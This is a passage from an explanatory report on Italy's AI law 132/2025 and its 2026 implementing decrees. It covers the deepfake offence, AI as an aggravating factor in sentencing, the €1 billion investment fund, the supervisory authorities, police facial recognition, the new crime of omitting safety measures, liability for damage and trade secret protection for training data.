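If the classmate is under 18, prosecutors may also be able to use the law on child pornography, which covers realistic virtual images made from pictures of minors. They can bring that charge without a complaint, and can then bring the connected deepfake charge without one too.

A parody with a clear label across the image should fall outside Article 612-quater, since a reasonable viewer would not take it for real. A label outside the image matters less. In June 2026 a Five Star Movement deputy posted an AI-generated selfie of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Donald Trump, according to Adnkronos' *Meloni-Trump, deputato M5S pubblica 'selfie'* (2026). The image carried the logo of an Instagram account, where the account's owner wrote that the image was obviously AI-generated. Many users who saw it on the deputy's Facebook page did not question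 whether it was genuine, and Meloni's party called on prosecutors to act.

Someone who sees only the shared copy won't see a disclaimer on another account, so the selfie might well meet the test of deception. Unjust harm would be harder to prove, because the constitution protects satire and criticism of politicians. The Italian law itself did not require a label, because Parliament had dropped the duty to mark AI-made content.

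A man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it on his laptop does not commit the deepfake offence. He may commit it by sending the image to a friend, if the colleague suffers harm as a result. Even making or keeping a fake nude of a child can be a crime under the child pornography law.

### Heavier sentences for other crimes

Article 26 adds a general aggravating circumstance to the criminal code. A court can increase the sentence for any crime by up to a third if the offender used AI as an insidious means, if AI made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend themselves, or if it made the consequences worse. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask a pensioner for money should probably receive a longer sentence under this rule, which would raise the maximum for ordinary fraud from three years to four. Using AI is not enough on its own, so a fraudster who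 only asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in his emails should not receive a longer sentence.

Picotti warns that the new circumstance may overlap with elements of existing crimes. Fraud, for example, already requires deception, so a court that increased the sentence because a cloned voice was deceptive might count the same fact twice.

Three crimes have separate penalties when the offender uses AI:

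- Deceiving people in order to interfere with their political rights carries two to six years in prison instead of one to five. An example would be a cloned voice telling voters that the election is on another day.
- Rigging share prices under the civil code, which mainly concerns unlisted companies, carries two to seven years instead of one to five.
- Market manipulation under the finance code carries two to seven years and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million.

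The April 2024 draft had a different list of specific sentence increases, which included impersonation, fraud, computer fraud and money laundering but not deceiving voters. In the final text, the crimes dropped from that list fall under the general aggravating circumstance, which requires proof that AI made a difference.

In a survey of the criminal provisions, Vaccari considers it inevitable that a law covering so many sectors would affect criminal law. Picotti accepts that the law is an important step, but argues that criminal law should be a last resort and that Parliament relied too much on new crimes and longer sentences. The government continued in the same direction in 2026 with an offence on missing safety measures. Picotti's criticism applies better to the sentence increases than to Article 612-quater, because the 2019 offence on intimate images was written for real pictures that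 were meant to stay private.

### The first investigations

Police suspect several schoolchildren of making deepfakes. On 1 October 2026, InfoOggi's *Rimini, denunciato minorenne per immagini manipolate con l'IA* (2026) reported that police in Rimini had referred a minor to prosecutors over AI-manipulated images. In Bologna, juvenile prosecutors are investigating a boy over manipulated intimate images, according to Zazoom's *Foto alterate al Minghetti Indagato un minorenne per diffusione dei contenuti* (2026).

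Sky TG24's *Foto studentesse alterate con l'IA in chat di classe* (2026) reported on 6 December that a boy in Naples had admitted altering photos of schoolgirls that ended up in a class chat. Investigators have not ruled out that other pupils passed them on. The boy is 13 or 14, and his exact age is decisive because criminal responsibility in Italy begins at 14. Anyone 14 or older who knowingly forwarded the photos could also be liable.

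It is uncertain whether prosecutors are relying on Article 612-quater in any of these three cases, since they may prefer the child pornography provisions.

Italy's best-known deepfake trial is for aggravated defamation, because Article 612-quater cannot apply to acts committed before it existed. A 43-year-old man in Sassari is accused of putting Meloni's face on the bodies of pornographic actresses in 2020, when she was a member of parliament. *Fake you!* (Cossu, 2026) reports that the prosecutor called the crime exceptionally serious but asked for only two months in prison on 4 December 2026. Article 612-quater carries a minimum sentence of one year.

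Meloni is seeking a symbolic €100,000 in damages and told the court she wanted to deter people from doing the same to other women. The defence asked for an acquittal, arguing that the technical evidence did not show that the accused had made the videos. The judge put off the verdict until January 2027.

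## 2026: the €1 billion fund, the supervisory authorities and the implementing decrees

Law 132/2025 authorised investment in Italian technology companies and named the bodies that supervise AI. It left the government to set rules on those bodies' powers, police use of AI and liability for damage, which the government did in two legislative decrees in September and October 2026.

### Where the €1 billion comes from

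Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, such as quantum computing and 5G. The money takes the form of equity and quasi-equity, not grants.

Investing in equity means buying shares. If a fund pays €2 million for a fifth of a start-up and a buyer later pays €50 million for the whole company, the fund receives €10 million. If the start-up fails, the fund loses its money. Quasi-equity lies between a share and a loan. One common form is a convertible loan, which the company either repays with interest or turns into shares.

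Two classes of company qualify. The first covers innovative small and medium-sized businesses with strong growth potential, at any stage from early experiments to expansion. The second covers other highly innovative companies in the same fields, including large ones, that the state wants to develop into "national technology champions". Companies in both classes must operate in Italy, but Article 23 does not require them to have Italian owners.

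CDP Venture Capital, a fund manager controlled by the state investment bank Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, makes the investments. It can set up new funds or use funds it already runs. The enterprise ministry, the prime minister's digital department and ACN have unpaid representatives on the funds' governing bodies.

Up to €1 billion can come from an existing venture capital fund, which Parliament created in the 2019 budget law, so whatever goes to AI is no longer available for other start-ups. Article 23 sets no minimum, no timetable and no share for AI, so much of the money could go to cybersecurity or telecoms. It also requires the ministry to update its 2019 investment rules, which did not provide for the larger companies. Article 27 bars the law from adding to public spending, except for €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI trials at the foreign ministry.

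The Democratic Party voted against the bill in June 2025. It complained in Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that the bill lacked resources. The majority replied in the Senate that Japan had also invested one billion, but this did not address the source of the money.

The government has since provided €100 million to train teachers through the October decree, according to Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026). Article 24 forbids the decrees from adding to public spending, so this money presumably comes from existing budgets too. In a press release on the draft decrees, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the Consiglio dei Ministri called training the condition that makes the national AI strategy possible.

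### Government agencies as supervisors

Article 20 divides supervision mainly between two agencies. AgID promotes AI and is the notifying authority for the bodies that check high-risk systems. ACN, the main market surveillance authority, inspects AI systems, imposes fines and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU. The Bank of Italy, Consob (the financial markets regulator) and IVASS (the insurance supervisor) oversee AI in the firms they already regulate. For example, the Bank of Italy is responsible when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, while ACN is responsible when a supermarket uses AI to rank job applicants.

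The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and AgID also answers to the prime minister's office, so opposition senators wanted independent authorities instead. The AI Act requires supervisors to act independently and without bias, but for most uses it does not require a body outside government. ACN also had practical advantages, since it already enforced cybersecurity rules and a new authority would have required spending that Article 27 did not allow.

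The objection is strongest where ACN has a stake in the outcome. It must inspect AI used by ministries in its own government, and it also promotes AI for cybersecurity. Because it sits on the bodies that govern the investment funds, it may have to fine a company it helped finance.

The AI Act is stricter about who supervises certain high-risk uses in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Article 74(8) requires states to choose the data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. The Italian law had only preserved the Garante's existing powers. Legislative Decree 179/2026 put the Garante in charge of the areas in Article 74(8), including biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The critics therefore got an independent supervisor for some of the most sensitive uses. ACN still supervises most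 of the others, such as AI that marks exams or decides who receives welfare benefits.

### Inspections, fines and test environments

The government adopted Decree 179/2026 on 7 October 2026, three days before its one-year deadline. Until the decree took effect on 23 October, ACN lacked detailed rules on how to use its powers. Article 24 of Law 132/2025 had required the government to let the authority demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site without notice, and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. The decree sets out the inspection powers and the system of fines.

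Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For example, the Act bans most software that reads employees' emotions at work. A small company with a turnover of €10 million that sold such software would risk a fine of up to €700,000.

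ACN can't yet enforce the whole AI Act because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2027, as *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026) reported in July. The Act's bans already apply, and its transparency duties for chatbots and AI-made content followed on 2 August 2026. On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems used to create sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material, according to *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026). The grace period for systems already on the market to start marking their output ended the same day. Italy can therefore now punish the company behind an app that undresses people in photos, while the deepfake offence applies to those who share the pictures.

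AgID and ACN must also jointly run test environments where companies can try out new systems under supervision before selling them. An English report by Il Sole 24 Ore on the draft called this the "Italian AI Experimentation Space". Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test. It must still pay for any damage it causes to others.

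### Live facial recognition

Legislative Decree 160/2026, dated 9 September and in force since 30 September, covers policing, crime and compensation. Under the AI Act, national laws may allow police to use live biometric identification in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act.

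Italy now allows police to use facial recognition in specified cases with judicial authorisation, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). For example, police who believe a murder suspect will pass through Milan's main station could ask for permission to compare travellers' faces with the suspect's. They could not do the same for a pickpocket, because ordinary theft is not on the EU's list of offences. The decree also bans biometric databases built by indiscriminately collecting data from the web.

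A separate rule covers places and events with particular public order needs. Cameras may record people's faces and link them to the identity details on their tickets, as Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains. The police may use facial recognition only after a crime, and the system deletes the data automatically after seven days. If a football fan throws a flare at a steward, officers can match the recording to a ticket and find the fan's name, but the stadium will also have stored the faces and names of thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

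Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticised the draft for allowing police to use AI without effective judicial control. Requiring a judicial authority to authorise live identification partly addresses this criticism. But in Italian law "judicial authority" can mean a prosecutor as well as a judge, and a prosecutor who leads the investigation is a weaker check on the police. The Garante had wanted to grant the authorisation itself.

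### A crime of missing safety measures

The decree adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code. Suppose a company supplies a city with AI that controls its traffic lights. The AI Act treats such a system as high-risk when it is a safety component. To deliver on time, the engineer in charge leaves out the mechanism that switches every light to flashing amber if two crossing roads both get green, and one night both roads get green at the same time.

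The engineer is guilty only if the system is high-risk, so a chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines would normally fall outside the offence. The engineer must have been designing, training, producing, selling or professionally using the system, and must have omitted technical safety measures or human oversight. The omission must also have put life, individual or public safety, or the security of the state in concrete danger. Nobody has to be hurt, but incomplete paperwork alone is not enough. The engineer must also have acted with intent or gross negligence. The draft reduced the sentence by between a sixth and a third for gross negligence (Rinaldini 2026, in *Intelligenza artificiale*).

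The article also punishes people who tamper with a high-risk system and cause the same dangers. Article 24 of the law authorised the government to create offences involving missing safety measures but did not mention tampering, so a defendant might argue that the government exceeded its delegation. The government's explanatory report presents the rule as a way to avoid gaps.

The published penalties appear milder than those in the draft, which the government had sent to Parliament as no. 418 on 24 June 2026.

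| Conduct | Danger | Prison term in the draft, according to Rinaldini | Prison term in the decree, according to NT+ Diritto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing measures | Life or individual safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Missing measures | Public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Missing measures | State security | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Tampering | Life or individual safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
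| Tampering | Public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Tampering | State security | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

Written evidence to the Chamber of Deputies in July had criticised the wording of the offence, its prison terms and the safeguards for companies that comply with the AI Act. On 4 August the government changed the text to provide separately for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. The change probably helps businesses that buy AI more than those that make it.

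Picotti had warned that the delegation would lead to new offences without clear guiding criteria. The decree is narrower than the delegation, which was not limited to high-risk systems and allowed punishment for ordinary negligence. Rinaldini welcomes the narrow scope but fears that courts could interpret gross negligence so broadly that companies are punished for any serious technical failure. Experts can disagree about what a careful engineer should have foreseen, especially while technical standards are still changing.

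The AI Act's duties on risk management and human oversight will not apply to uses such as traffic control until 2 December 2027, or to AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. Until then, subject to the decree's transitional rules, the engineer's lawyer could argue that no rule yet required the missing mechanism, and a prosecutor could reply that other safety law did. The defence seems stronger if the only duty comes from the AI Act, because people must be able to know in advance what criminal law requires of them.

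Companies can also be liable under Legislative Decree 231/2001 if someone in the company commits the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or reaching the market sooner can count as an advantage, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*. The draft set fines of 600 to 1,000 units, or about €155,000 to €1.5 million. It also let courts bar a company from public contracts, which could hurt a supplier of traffic lights more than the fine. The same system now covers the deepfake offence, for which the draft set fines of 200 to 700 units.

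A company may be liable even if nobody can identify the individual who committed the offence. Rinaldini considers this important for AI because many people, inside and outside a company, may share responsibility for one system. Businesses that use no high-risk AI may only need to document that they have checked for it.

### An injured cyclist's claim

A cyclist who breaks a leg at the junction and sues the supplier would normally have to prove that the supplier was at fault and that this caused the accident, even though the supplier holds most of the evidence. Decree 160/2026 helps her in several ways.

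She can bring the case in a court near her home. Under Article 17 of the AI law, disputes about how an AI system works go to an ordinary tribunal rather than a justice of the peace, however small the sum. She can then ask the judge to order the supplier to hand over technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the supplier refuses, the judge may count the refusal as evidence for her version of events.

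If the documents show that the supplier broke a safety duty by leaving out the flashing amber mechanism, the court presumes that this breach caused the accident, so she does not need an expert to reconstruct why the software turned the light green. The supplier can presumably still rebut this, for example with video of her riding into the junction before her light changed.

Despite the presumption, the claimant must still prove the breach. If she relies on the AI Act's high-risk duties, she faces the same problem as the prosecutor until December 2027. The EU's 2024 product liability directive may help her more with newer systems. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed rules on evidence and causation for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, so Italy has acted without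 a common EU model.

Finally, the draft lets the cyclist claim directly from the supplier's liability insurer. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) pointed out that it doesn't oblige anyone to buy insurance. Victims of Italian road accidents can also claim directly from insurers, but drivers must have cover. If the supplier has no policy, or its policy excludes AI, the new right doesn't help the cyclist.

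Insurers may be reluctant to offer cover. Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at IVASS, said that they lack reliable data on how often advanced AI causes damage and how much that damage costs, according to Radiocor's *AI*. An error in one model used by thousands of companies could also lead to many claims at once. De Pascalis added that causation is hard to establish when developers, suppliers, distributors and users are all involved. The presumption helps victims with that problem, but it may lead insurers to charge more.

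### Training data as a trade secret

Decree 179/2026 extends trade secret protection to the components used to train AI, as Studio Cataldi explains. The draft decree, no. 421, described these components as business information and technical experience concerning data, algorithms and mathematical methods. Italian industrial property law already protected such information if it was secret, had commercial value because it was secret and was subject to reasonable security measures.

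A company that spends two years selecting and labelling 100,000 photographs of faulty welds can therefore stop a former employee from taking the collection to a competitor. The protection would not give it ownership of photographs that anyone can find online, but its selection and labels might still be secret.

Article 16 of the AI law had gone further, delegating to the government a comprehensive set of rules on using data, algorithms and mathematical methods to train AI. The rules had to define the rights and duties of anyone using them for training, provide for damages, injunctions and penalties, and send disputes to the specialised business courts. Trade secret law already offers damages and injunctions, and those courts already hear trade secret cases. By relying on trade secret law, the government could meet much of the requirements on remedies and courts without building a new system.

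The decree seems to fall short on the first requirement. Trade secret law protects a developer from people who copy its methods, but it does not settle when the developer may use other people's data or what it owes them. Studio Cataldi presents the decree as implementing Article 24 and does not mention Article 16. At best, the government has partly fulfilled the Article 16 delegation. The deadline for doing so was normally 10 October 2026, so broader rules would probably need a new mandate from Parliament.

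Secrecy may also make it harder to enforce other people's rights. A newspaper that suspects a developer of ignoring its copyright reservation needs to know what the developer copied. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material, and Italian law cannot remove that duty, but the summary might not identify individual articles. The injured cyclist could face the same problem if the supplier claims that the documents she needs contain trade secrets. The judge would then have to decide how much she and her experts may see.
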